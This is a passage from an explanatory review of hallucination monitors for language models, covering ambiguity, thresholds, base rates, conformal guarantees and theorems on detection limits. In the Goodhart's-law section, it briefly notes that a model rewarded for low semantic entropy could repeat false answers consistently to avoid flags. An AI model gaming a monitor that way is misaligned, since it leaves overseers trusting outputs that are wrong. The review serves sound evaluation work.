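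Contested questions are an extreme case. One of the test sets had 100 yes-or-no questions, such as "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?" For about 82 of them, the reference accepted both "yes" and "no", so disagreement between samples on those questions was no sign of error. Semantic entropy had a rejection ratio of only 0.09 on the whole set.

Some flags on ambiguous questions catch wrong answers. On AmbigQA, Qwen3 14B answered 50% of the ambiguous questions correctly and 55% of the unambiguous ones, even though any valid answer to an ambiguous question counted as correct.

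Ambiguous questions also don't always make a model's answers disagree. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.54 for detecting ambiguous questions in AmbigQA with Llama 3.1 8B. If a model interprets a question the same way every time, its answers agree and the monitor passes them. A user who meant something else then gets a confident answer to a different question, with no warning.

### What asking for clarification recovers

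If the user explains which reading they meant, the model stops giving answers that are valid only for other readings. In the rock example, specifying the continental crust could change the answers from a five-five split to ten of granite, and the semantic entropy would fall from 0.69 to 0. But someone has to notice the ambiguity first. *Knowing but Not Showing* finds that models can recognize ambiguous questions but rarely ask the user to clarify them.

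*Mind the Ambiguity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much clarification can improve medical answers. The researchers had a language model rewrite clear exam questions as vague ones, for example by leaving out clinical details. They gave the vague questions to four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. If a detector judged a question ambiguous, the researchers replaced it with the clear original, as if the user had supplied the missing details.

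A detector that reads the model's activations raised accuracy by an average of 9.5 percentage points across the four models and three sets of questions, with gains ranging from 4.8 to 17.5 points. A detector that only prompts the model, which a black-box operator could also use, raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points.

The gains in practice are likely to be smaller, because the simulated user always supplied exactly the missing information, whereas a real patient may not know which details matter. All the questions in this test were vague, so the results do not show how often a system would bother users who had asked a clear question. The white-box detector may also have learned to recognize the style of the rewritten questions, which would help explain why its AUROC for telling vague questions from clear ones was above 0.95 in most tests.

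Liu and colleagues measured the accuracy of the answers but not false alarms, so the benefit for a hallucination monitor is uncertain. It might be small on their questions, because semantic entropy barely distinguished the vague versions from the clear ones, with an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.62. The missing details made the models less accurate but did not make their answers vary much more.

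## What goes wrong when a score decides whether an answer is shown?

When a monitor flags an answer, the system can withhold it, replace it with a new one, send it to a person or show it with a warning. *Detecting Hallucinations in LLM Responses Using Token-Level Log-Probability Signals* (Eliseev and Maksimova, 2026) describes a system that combines the first two. A classifier scores each answer before the user sees it. If the risk score is above the threshold, the system generates another answer or tells the user that it cannot give a reliable one.

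Generating a new answer whenever the monitor rejects one gives false answers more chances to get through. Suppose a model does not know a fact and invents a new answer at every attempt, and the monitor catches 70% of false answers. With one attempt, the chance that a false answer reaches the user is 30%. If the system makes up to five attempts and shows the first answer that passes, that chance rises to 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, assuming the scores are independent.

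### Better models make flags less reliable

The table shows how 1,000 answers fare under a monitor that flags 70% of false answers and 20% of true ones. False answers make up 30% of the total in the first column and 4% in the second.

| | 30% false | 4% false |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | 300 | 40 |
| False answers flagged | 210 | 28 |
| True answers flagged | 140 | 192 |
| Share of flags that are right | 60% | 12.7% |
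| False answers passed | 90 | 12 |
| Share of passed answers that are false | 13.8% | 1.5% |

The better model makes 87% fewer errors, but the monitor raises only 37% fewer flags. Reviewers read 1.7 flagged answers for each error they find with the weaker model and 7.9 with the better one. If they have time for only 100 of the better model's 220 flags and pick them at random, they find about 13 of its 40 errors.

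Withholding flagged answers also becomes harder to justify as the model improves. The system withholds two true answers for every three errors it stops with the weaker model, but almost seven for every error with the better one. Withholding is then worthwhile only if showing a false answer does about seven times as much harm as withholding a true one. For 60% of flags to be correct again, the monitor would have to flag only 2% of true answers while still catching 70% of errors. The table also assumes that the better model's errors are no harder to detect than the weaker model's.

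An operator who can accept few false alarms needs to know how many errors a monitor catches within that limit, which AUROC does not show. Pawar and colleagues measured the share of errors their methods caught when the limit was set between 1% and 15% of true answers flagged. On some tasks, the best method changed with the limit. When the limit rose from 5% to 15%, the methods caught many more errors on three tasks, including questions about finance and law, but few more on financial summaries or long documents.

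The base rate also varies between subjects. *HalluScan* (2026) counted 186 hallucinations in 200 answers to scientific questions and 5 in 200 answers to common-sense questions. Thresholds chosen on subjects with many errors had an F1 of 0.06 on the common-sense questions, compared with 0.05 for flagging every answer.

Published error rates can mislead if their denominator does not match what the monitor checks. If a model answers 400 of 1,000 questions, gets 100 of those answers wrong and declines the other 600 questions, its error rate is 10% per question but 25% per answer. For a monitor that checks only answers, the base rate of errors is 25%.

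### What filtering leaves behind

Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are false, and the monitor misses half of the false ones and flags 10% of the true ones. The system withholds 100 false answers and 80 true ones. It shows the other 820, of which 100 are false, so the error rate falls from 20% to 12.2%.

The monitor rated all 100 of those remaining errors safe. Many are probably errors that the model makes consistently, for the reasons given in the previous section. Running the same monitor again with the same threshold would find few or none of them. A second monitor that catches half of all errors might catch 50 of these if its mistakes are unrelated to the first monitor's, but it could catch almost none if it relies on the same signal.

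An operator who checks only flagged answers never sees these errors. To estimate how many there are, someone has to check a random sample of the answers that passed. A sample of 200 would contain about 24 errors in this example, but only about three in the earlier example with a base rate of 4%, which is too few for a precise estimate.

### How readers treat a marked answer

A warning leaves the decision to the reader. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 5,151 people rated a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The answer came with a confidence label, a percentage, information about sources or no mark. The marks had a small effect on ratings of accuracy and trust, but the effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of medical answers whichever mark they saw.

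Part of the difficulty is that people interpret "confidence" differently. Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight users. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One said that high confidence would mean the system had already checked the answer, so she would not need to. Eight interviews are too few to establish how common each interpretation is, but the last one is risky because the errors that remain after filtering are the ones most likely to be marked high-confidence.

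These experiments measured opinions, and changing what people do with an answer seems to be harder. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 400 people used a model's advice to solve logic problems and estimate quantities from images. The experiment tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighted uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer. According to the summary, warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour, and making advice harder to use can reduce reliance on it without helping people tell good advice from bad.

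*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work in which displaying confidence scores brought users' trust closer to the system's real accuracy but did not improve their decisions, apparently because users could not tell right answers from wrong ones that had the same score.

Some of the evidence is positive. *PaperTrail* (2026) reviews several laboratory studies, including one in which highlighting by confidence helped users catch errors. It also reports that uncertainty cues can reduce excessive reliance, though users often take longer. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting led people to rely less on wrong answers but also to reject more right ones.

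In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), all six ways of displaying factuality scores made people trust the model more on average. Trust rose among people who had initially rated the answer as inaccurate and fell among those who had rated it as accurate.

Warnings may also affect how people judge answers that don't carry one. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), a study of a tool that highlights fallacies on web pages, discusses the "implied truth effect", in which people judge unlabelled content to be more accurate than it is. One participant said that highlights might make readers assume the rest of the text was fine. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) suggests that labels on AI-generated images may have the same effect. It also found that people believed true claims less when the accompanying image had a label.

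Neither study tested hallucination warnings, but the monitor in the table above could have similar effects. With the weaker model, 90 false answers would appear without a warning and might gain credibility. With the better model, 192 of the 220 warnings would be on true answers and might make readers doubt them.

### Why a threshold fails in a new setting

A threshold works as intended when new questions resemble the ones used to set it. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) set thresholds on half of a dataset so that the system would decline a chosen share of questions. On the other half, the share it declined was within 1.2 percentage points of the target on average.

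A threshold misses its target by more when the questions used to set it differ from those it is applied to. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) tested 19 scores in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*. They used 500 checked questions to set a threshold that should catch a given share of false answers, then applied it to 1,000 TriviaQA questions. The table shows the average distance from the target for Llama 3 8B, in percentage points, for each source of the 500 questions.

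| Score | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 3.5 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| Mean log-probability | 3.0 | 9.3 | 10.3 |
| P(True) | 3.5 | 8.7 | 25.5 |
| Stated confidence | 17.2 | 18.2 | 28.0 |

With a deviation of 25 points, a threshold meant to catch 70% of errors catches 45% or 95%. Stated confidence missed the target even on the same kind of question. This is probably because models tend to give the same few round numbers, so a small change in the threshold can flag many answers at once. Only four of the 19 scores, including semantic entropy, stayed within 10 points of the target in every test. The tests did not measure false alarms, so a threshold that catches the intended share of errors could still flag far more true answers than expected.

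One cause of these failures is that the same score can mean different things in different tasks. A probability of 0.6 for the top option is weak evidence if there are two options and much stronger if there are 50. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) suggests this as one reason a single probability threshold did not carry over between tasks. Instructions can also affect a score. When Bakman and colleagues told models to be confident and avoid hesitation, most scores became worse at separating wrong answers from correct ones, though scores based on agreement between answers were less affected.

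Trained detectors can also carry over the hallucination rate of their training data. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) found that a detector trained on summaries with few hallucinations marked too little text as false on other data, while one trained on answers with many hallucinations marked too much. That rate may depend on how developers choose to label the data. Eliseev and Maksimova labelled their training answers with a weighted formula and picked weights that classed about 35% of them as hallucinations.

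Language has a similar effect. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models that choose from fixed options and return a probability for each. For each model, they set a threshold so that 95% of the accepted answers in English were right. With the same threshold and questions, the accuracy of accepted answers averaged 92.6% in 13 other languages and 90.0% in Tamil. The error rate in Tamil was therefore twice that in English (10% instead of 5%), even though fewer answers were accepted (80% instead of 85%).

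The threshold failed because accuracy fell more than confidence did. In Tamil, accuracy fell by 7.8 points and confidence by 5.0. The ranking also got worse, with the AUROC in Tamil falling from 0.895 to 0.853. Tests translated by a language model may hide part of this problem, because the models did better on them than on human translations in all 23 comparisons.

A fixed threshold can also hold back too many right answers. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sent three commercial services 1,000 voice-assistant requests in 51 languages. Each service had to identify what the user wanted, and any answer with a probability below 0.9 went to a person. GPT-6 Luna handled 59% of the English requests automatically, compared with 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. It correctly recognized a question about the time in both English and Swahili, but its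 probability was 0.98 in English and 0.52 in Swahili, so the Swahili answer went to a person.

GPT-6 Luna seldom made errors on the requests it handled automatically in any language, with an error rate of 5.1% in English and at most 8.1% elsewhere. The main effect on Swahili speakers was delay, because 32% of their requests went to a person even though the model had the right answer, compared with 22% in English. An operator who monitored only the error rate could easily miss this. Among requests that a service got right in both languages, the share handled automatically was on average 8.6 to 11.7 points higher in English, and translating the requests into English first cut this gap to between 0.8 and 1.4 points.

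Both language studies used fixed answer options. Open-ended answers vary in more ways, such as length and phrasing, so there is little reason to expect thresholds to transfer better for them.

### What a conformal method guarantees

Conformal prediction is a way of setting a threshold with a statistical guarantee. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, apply it to long answers. The aim is to delete doubtful claims so that, in at least 80% of answers, every claim left is true. The basic version works as follows:

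1. The operator collects N questions like those the system will receive. The model answers them, and a program splits each answer into separate claims.
2. A person or another model labels every claim true or false, and the monitor gives each one a risk score.
3. For each answer, the operator finds V, the lowest risk score of any false claim. A threshold below V would delete every false claim in that answer. If the answer has no false claims, V is infinite.
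4. The operator sorts the N values of V from highest to lowest. The threshold is the value at position k, where k is (N + 1) × (1 − α) rounded up and α is the accepted failure rate.
5. In use, the system deletes every claim with a risk score above the threshold.

With 99 calibration answers and an α of 0.2, k is 100 × 0.8 = 80, so the threshold is the 80th highest V. If a new question comes from the same source as the other 99, its V is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It has an 80% chance of being in the top 80, and then the threshold is below it and every false claim disappears. (This assumes no ties.) In symbols,

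P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α

The argument does not require a good risk score or a calibrated model. But a poor score makes the method delete more claims, because false claims with low scores force the threshold down. For Gemma 3 12B, the best of the scores Rubashevskii and colleagues compared had an area under the precision-recall curve of only 0.24, against 0.14 for random scoring. To reach the 80% target, the basic method deleted about 81% of the true claims, leaving fewer than five claims per answer on average.

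The guarantee does not require an answer to be useful either, since an empty answer contains no false claims. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that strict targets often produced empty or uninformative answers. They recommend reporting how many answers are not empty and how often those are correct.

"True" here means labeled as true. Rubashevskii and colleagues used labels from GPT-4o, which had an F1 of 0.90 against human judgments on a sample of 40 claims. If a popular myth is labeled as true, it also counts as true under the guarantee.

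### Why the guarantee can fail for a subject or after an update

The 80% is an average over both questions like those in the calibration set and possible calibration sets. With 99 answers, the long-run rate for any particular set would typically be within about four points of 80%.

A guarantee about the average can hold despite large differences between subjects. For Gemma 3 12B, the share of answers with no false claims averaged 80.0% over eight subjects, as intended, but it was 87.7% for films and 65.1% for artworks. A user who asked only about artworks would therefore get an answer with at least one false claim about 35% of the time.

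Rubashevskii and colleagues reduced these differences by training a small network to predict from each question how strict the threshold should be. The rates for the eight subjects then ranged from 77.7% to 81.4%, and the share of true claims deleted hardly changed. However, the formal guarantee still covers only the average. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that a finite calibration set cannot give an exact guarantee for each individual question without strong assumptions.

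A change to the system can invalidate the guarantee even if the questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small models on tasks with fixed options. In this version of the method, the system returns a list of options that should include the right one at least 90% of the time. They varied only the temperature and the quantization (how coarsely a computer rounds the model's parameters to save memory).

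On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the lists included the right option 90.2% of the time when the settings matched those used for calibration. When the settings differed, the average was 63.9% and the worst case was 50.8%. In some other tests, the loss was small or the lists included the right option more often than intended.

Changing the temperature after calibration can remove the right answer from the options a system lists. Suppose calibration at a temperature of 1 leads the system to list every option with a probability of at least 0.1. On one question, a wrong option has a probability of 0.8 and the right one 0.2, so both are listed. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 0.94 and 0.06, and the right option drops out. A model update can shift the probabilities in the same way, and the provider may not announce it.

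Doula and Mühlhäuser describe a cautious remedy of finding the threshold for every combination of settings and using whichever threshold produces the longest lists. This restores the guarantee for the combinations tested but cannot extend it to a future model.

Chen and colleagues found similar failures in open-ended answers based on source texts. When they set the threshold using claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to answers from a small open model, the share of answers without false claims could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. This share also fell when they replaced some of the true claims with plausible false ones. Adding a similar share of false claims to the calibration set brought it back to the target but left many more answers empty.

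*C-GRPO* (2026) derives a limit on how far the success rate can fall, based on how much the new questions differ from the calibration set. In one test, with calibration on school mathematics and new questions from graduate-level science, the rate stayed well above this limit. But to use the limit, an operator must know how much the new questions differ, which usually requires data from the new setting.

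### What recalibration and selective answering achieve

Recalibration uses checked answers to convert a model's confidence into more accurate probabilities. One common method, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by a constant chosen to fit those answers. Du and colleagues used 500 checked questions per language to reduce average calibration error from 4.1% to 2.9%. Temperature scaling does not change which option a model chooses, so accuracy stayed the same. The constant fitted to English left the models underconfident by 2.1 points in the other languages.

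Recalibration can undo some of the harm from post-training. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) found that, across four training recipes, preference training raised overconfidence by an average of 9.3 points while accuracy hardly changed. Temperature scaling brought calibration error back to about its level before preference training. AUROC also stayed much the same, so preference training had mostly inflated the confidence scores without making them worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

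Calibration can also make confidence scores less accurate if the relation it relies on changes. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrates confidence using agreement between answers instead of labels. When the language changed, its best version had a calibration error of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for unadjusted token probabilities. But when the type of mathematics problem changed, a version that adjusted the token probabilities directly did worse than the unadjusted probabilities.

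In selective answering, also called calibrated abstention, the system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold chosen to meet an error target. Du and colleagues tested this with a separate threshold for each language and a target of 95% accuracy. When they set the thresholds using 50 checked questions per language, accepted answers to new questions were 93.7% accurate. With 500, they were 94.9% accurate. The trade-off was that the models answered fewer questions in other languages (73% on average, and 60% in Tamil) than in English (85%).

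A threshold fitted to meet a target exactly will often miss it on new data. Yao and colleagues fitted thresholds for an error rate of 5% in each language and tested them on other requests. The error rate averaged 5.1% to 5.2%, but about half of the thresholds produced error rates above 5%. An operator who needs more certainty can use a statistical test to accept only thresholds whose error rate is very probably below the limit. With at least 300 checked requests per language, a threshold passed this test in more than half of the cases on two of the three services, but not on the third.

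Stating a minimum confidence in the prompt is much easier, but it works poorly. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, raising the stated minimum from 50% to 90% changed the share of unanswered questions by less than five percentage points for each of eight open models. For seven of the eight, applying a 75% threshold outside the model gave better results than stating it in the prompt.

Models also differ in how readily they pass a task to a person. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) used how often models escalated to infer their estimates of their own accuracy. Some models were mostly overconfident and others mostly underconfident, and a larger model from the same family could err in either direction. An operator who upgrades to a larger model therefore has to test whether the old threshold is still safe.

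### When the score becomes a target

Any score becomes less useful as a measure once people or training procedures optimize it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. A model can lower its risk score by making fewer errors, or by making the same errors more consistently or assigning them higher probability. For example, if developers reward a model for low semantic entropy, giving the same false answer every time earns as much reward as giving the true one.

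The same can happen without any training. An operator who tries 20 versions of a prompt and keeps the one with the fewest flags may have found the prompt that produces the fewest errors, or the one whose errors are least likely to be flagged. The operator can tell which only by checking the truth of answers to questions that weren't used to choose the prompt.

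## Could a better score remove these errors?

A better score can remove some of a monitor's errors, but not those that occur because a true answer and a false one look the same to the monitor. Suppose two situations give the monitor identical observations, but the answer is true in the first and false in the second. Any rule must flag both answers or pass both, so it either raises a false alarm in the first situation or misses an error in the second.

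Randomizing the rule doesn't help. A monitor that flags such answers with probability f has a false alarm rate of f and a miss rate of 1 − f. The two rates add up to 1, so no choice of f does better than a coin toss.

"Observations" here means everything the monitor can use, including information it already contains. A judge model can reject "Sydney" as the capital of Australia from the text alone because its training data included the correct answer, Canberra. The argument applies only when nothing available to the monitor depends on the fact in question.

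### Two theorems about honest answers

Mason and Anand, who found the inverted confidence scores described earlier, base two theorems on this idea. Their example is the question "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" In one possible world, the study exists, and an honest model reports its conclusion. In another, neither the researcher nor the study exists, and an honest model declines to answer.

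Theorem 1 concerns a model that answers from the question alone. Let π(r | q) be the probability that it gives response r to question q. The model counts as honest, with a margin of error ε, if it meets the condition that fits the world it is in:

- If the question has a verifiable answer, π(correct answer | q) ≥ 1 − ε.
- If it has none, π(declining | q) ≥ 1 − ε.

The theorem states that if a question has an answer in one world and none in the other, no such model can be honest in both when ε is below 0.5. The question is the same in both worlds, so the probabilities are too. Honesty in both would require

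π(correct answer | q) + π(declining | q) ≥ 2(1 − ε) > 1

which is impossible, because the probabilities of two different responses cannot add up to more than 1. With a margin of 0.1, each response would need a probability of at least 0.9.

This restricts only the model that answers. A monitor that searches a database of publications gets different results in the two worlds, so the theorem does not apply to it. The theorem also assumes that the model is the same whether or not the study exists. But if the study existed, it might have appeared in the training data and changed the model. The conflict remains only when training gave the model no information about whether the study exists.

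Theorem 2 is about whether rewards could teach a model to be honest when it can retrieve documents. The rewards come from a supervisor with a checking budget B. If checking a response takes no more than B, the supervisor sees the question, the response and the result of the check. Otherwise it sees only the question and the response.

Suppose the model offers a plausible conclusion for Dr. Yamamoto's study that is correct in one world and invented in the other, and checking it would exceed the budget in both. The supervisor then sees the same thing in both worlds and gives the same reward. Mason and Anand conclude that no learning procedure driven by these rewards can teach the model to give this response where it is correct and decline where it is invented.

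That conclusion goes further than the formal proof. The computer-checked part establishes that the training updates are identical in the two worlds, but Mason and Anand call the step from there to the model's final behaviour informal. The argument also leaves out what the model learns from other questions. It could learn from cases that are easy to check to decline whenever it finds no supporting document, and then decline the question about Dr. Yamamoto too.

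If each judge in a chain sees only the previous judge's output, later judges cannot recover a distinction that was missing from the first judge's observations. Mason and Anand's result excludes systems in which a later judge rereads the original answer or receives new information, such as a record of the documents retrieved.

### What token entropy adds

Mason and Anand propose that providers return token entropy along with the text, but entropy cannot show whether Dr. Yamamoto exists. The same model given the same question computes the same probabilities, and therefore the same entropy, in either case. Activations and the distribution of repeated answers are also the same, so they cannot show it either.

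Entropy can still help because it correlates with error on average across many questions. But its AUROC of 0.757 in the test described earlier measures how well it separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones, not true answers from false ones. A correct reply of "I don't know" to an unanswerable question usually has low entropy, which lowers the AUROC. On five other models, using only the top five candidates per token, the AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.88.

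Mason and Anand also measured how much accuracy an operator gains by checking some of the answers. Each method ranked the test's 800 answers (200 from each of four models), and the system checked those at the top of the ranking and replaced any fabrications with a refusal. The table shows the percentage of acceptable responses for three amounts of checking. The row for random choice is a calculation added for comparison and assumes that checking a wrong answer always fixes it.

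| How the system chose answers to check | 10% checked | 20% checked | 30% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 75.8 | 75.8 | 75.8 |
| Random choice (calculated) | 78.2 | 80.6 | 83.1 |
| Answer length | 79.2 | 82.8 | 87.6 |
| Token entropy | 81.7 | 86.7 | 90.2 |
| Entropy, with a lookup for citations | 81.1 | 87.7 | 91.8 |

Using entropy to choose which answers to check beat using length by 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points. With a budget of 10%, the system checked 80 answers. The gain of 5.9 points with entropy implies that about 47 of them were errors, compared with about 27 when the system chose by length and 19 when it chose at random. Even when it checked 30% of the answers, about 78 of the original 194 errors remained.

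The advantage over text might shrink against a stronger text baseline. Length was the only text signal tested, and the researchers had balanced the lengths of right and wrong answers within each type of question, which removes much of the information in length. The comparison did not include semantic entropy or a classifier trained on the text.

The models produced invented citations with low entropy and real ones with higher entropy, so entropy ranked the real citations as more likely to be errors. Mason and Anand suggest that this is because a plausible surname and year are easy to generate, while the exact details of a real paper are harder to recall. They therefore added a lookup that checks whether the cited source exists. It improved accuracy by 1.0 and 1.6 points at the two larger budgets but lowered it by 0.6 points at the smallest. The lookup also cannot detect when a real source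 doesn't support the claim it is cited for.

The paper is inconsistent about other fabrications. According to one caption, plausible inventions have high entropy, but according to another, fabricated responses have lower entropy than answers to knowable questions. An operator would need labelled answers to find out whether fabrications have higher or lower entropy in the model they use.

Mason and Anand argue that standard training cannot change entropy without also changing correctness. The earlier finding that preference training inflated confidence with almost no change in accuracy is evidence against this. Mason and Anand leave open whether deliberate training could make entropy independent of correctness.

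### Learning what is false from examples

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether a detector can learn to recognize hallucination from examples. They start with a finite or infinite list of possible worlds, each defined as the set of statements that are true in it. An adversary picks one world, K, as the real one, and picks G, the set of all statements the language model can produce. The model hallucinates if G contains any statement outside K.

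The detector then receives true statements one at a time, in an order the adversary chooses, and every true statement eventually appears. At each step the detector can check whether particular statements belong to a possible world or to G, and it guesses whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds if all its guesses are right from some point on.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector given only true examples can succeed for a list of worlds exactly when a learner could work out K itself. Earlier research on language learning had shown that few lists meet this condition.

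The difficulty appears in a small example where the statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In one possible world all of them are true, and for every n there is another world in which only the first n are true. The model can produce every statement, so it hallucinates in every world except the one where all of them are true.

Suppose the adversary shows statements 1 to 10 and keeps repeating them. The detector must eventually guess that the model hallucinates, because only those ten may be true. The adversary then shows 11, 12 and so on until the detector changes its guess, which it must do in case everything is true. The adversary then goes back to repeating, and the detector never settles. (The paper's own example has a world for each number i, containing all multiples of i, and it states that detection is impossible there. That is a mistake, because the smallest number shown eventually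 equals i and so identifies the world.)

With labelled false examples, detection becomes possible for every countable list of worlds. The adversary must now show every statement, correctly labelled as true or false. The detector reports hallucination as soon as it finds a statement that is labelled false and that the model can produce. If such a statement exists, the detector finds it after a finite number of steps.

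This detector doesn't generalize from its examples. It can detect hallucination only after someone has labelled one of the model's false statements. The theorem shows that labels contain the missing information, but not that a practical number of them is enough. Karbasi and colleagues say it is still an open question how many false examples are needed and how wrong labels affect detection.

Their verdict also applies to the model as a whole, whereas a monitor has to judge each answer. A model that can produce one false statement among a billion true ones counts as hallucinating. The setting has no prompts and no record of how often the model produces each statement, so the result can't be used to infer average error rates or AUROC. It also leaves out token probabilities and agreement between answers, the signals most monitors use. Karbasi and colleagues suggest studying whether a detector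 could identify when the density of hallucinations exceeds a limit, which would be closer to an operator's problem.

Contradictions provide a weaker kind of label. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that sees pairs of statements and knows only that one statement in each pair is true and the other is false. With error-free data, this learner can identify the truth in fewer cases than a learner that sees true statements. Two contradictory answers give a monitor even less information, because both may be false.

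### Why calibration does not pick out the false answer

Another group of theorems explains why a model with well-calibrated probabilities still makes errors. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved the original form of the limit on birthday errors described earlier. They use an estimate associated with Alan Turing: the share of facts in a sample that occur exactly once is roughly the share of facts in fresh text from the same source that will be new. A calibrated model has to give about that much probability to statements absent from its training data. Far more of these are false than true, so most of that probability goes to false ones. In the simplest case, with a probability of at least 99%,

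hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × F/H − 7/√n

where F is the number of facts, H the number of possible false statements and n the number of training documents.

The proof assumes training text without errors, at most one fact per document, no prompt, and unseen statements that are all equally likely to be true. The bound does not imply errors on facts that appear many times, or on arithmetic and other rule-based subjects. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a version with weaker assumptions gives no information once the training corpus is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements.

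Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that receive prompts and can say "I don't know". They also connected a model's errors to a classification test. Half the statements in the test are true ones drawn from the same source as the training text, and half are false ones picked at random. A classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements. Without prompts, and with V as the number of valid statements,

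error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at that one threshold. It is the difference between the share of the model's output that the classifier would accept and the share of text from the training source that it would accept. If V/E and δ are small and the classifier gets 10% of the test wrong, the model must err at least about 20% of the time.

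By the formula, a model with a low error rate also has a low misclassification rate, but this does not mean it is good at detecting its own errors. The test uses random false statements, while a monitor has to judge the false statements the model produces, which tend to be ones the model assigns high probability. Suppose a model repeats one popular myth 5% of the time and otherwise writes only true statements. The classifier does very well on the test because it rejects almost every random falsehood, but it accepts the myth, which is the only false statement the model produces.

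Calibration also limits what a score can do. Suppose the training data contains no information about a person's birthday, and a calibrated model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. The right date then has the same probability as each of the 364 wrong ones. A monitor can usefully infer that any date the model gives is almost certainly wrong, but it can't recognize the right date if the model happens to give it.

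False answers given with high confidence are a bigger problem. If a calibrated model gives 1,000 answers with a confidence of 0.95 each, about 50 are false, and a monitor can't tell which from the score because all 1,000 have the same one.

Hallucination is still avoidable. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does calculations, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is not calibrated in their sense because its output does not match the distribution of the training text.

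### Worst cases and typical cases

Worst-case theorems do not rule out monitors that work well most of the time. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) make this point about a related theorem, that every language model must answer infinitely many inputs falsely in some possible setting. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, they prove that enough good training data can still make the probability of meeting such an input arbitrarily small. For example, there are infinitely many questions longer than a million words, but users almost never ask one. Their proof concerns a model's answers, not the detection of errors, but the distinction between worst-case and typical performance also applies to monitors.

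Suppose a monitor receives only a "low" or "high" entropy label for each of 1,000 answers. Of the 800 low-entropy answers, 5% are false, and of the 200 high-entropy answers, 70% are false. Flagging the high-entropy group catches 140 of the 180 false answers and flags only 60 of the 820 true ones. The other 40 false answers have the same label as 760 true ones, so no formula applied to that label can flag them without also flagging those 760.

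The lowest possible share of wrong verdicts is a sum over all the observations o that a monitor can make:

Σ P(o) × min(P(true | o), P(false | o))

In the example, this sum is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30, or 10%. The argument from identical observations shows that the sum is above zero whenever a true and a false answer can look the same. Measuring whether it is, say, 1% or 30% requires tests on real answers.

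### What labels, internal signals and outside evidence add

There is strong evidence that training on labelled errors improves detection. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict whether an answer is right from the question, the answer and any images. The training answers came from seven models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, on 20 benchmarks. On 1,953 new answers from the same models, the trained model had an AUROC of 0.863, compared with 0.610 for stated confidence and 0.649 for their best simple text-based score, which combined stated confidence and answer length.

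Part of that lead depends on information that an operator may lack. The detector was given the names of the benchmark and of the model that wrote the answer, and without such details its AUROC was 0.813. Benchmarks differ in difficulty, so their names help to predict errors. But when several models answered the same question and only some were right, the detector still tended to rank the right answers higher, so it did more than recognize hard questions.

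Hayes and colleagues also tested the detector on thirteen models absent from its training, where its AUROC averaged 0.814. Variety in the labelled errors mattered a great deal. On eleven of these models, adding answers from three weaker sources to training data from the four strongest raised AUROC from 0.649 to 0.814. With 100 labelled answers from a new model, the researchers reduced calibration error from 0.21–0.30 to 0.05–0.08.

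These results show that a monitor limited to text can do much better than Mason and Anand's comparison with answer length suggests. They are consistent with the argument from identical observations, because the trained detector would still give the answer about Dr. Yamamoto the same score in both worlds. It learns from labels which verdict is more likely to be correct for answers of that kind.

Internal signals can improve detection further, though the gains varied widely in the earlier tests. These signals can also come from a model other than the one that wrote the answer. *Grounding Probes* (2026) gave a separate "observer" model the answers and retrieved documents, then trained a probe on the observer's activations to detect unsupported answers. The AUROC was between 0.879 and 0.894. Averaging the results of separate tasks lowered 0.894 to 0.859, so some of the score came from differences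 in hallucination rates between tasks. An operator with only text access to a chatbot could use this method by running an open model on their own machines. The probe detects whether the documents support an answer, so its usefulness depends on the documents.

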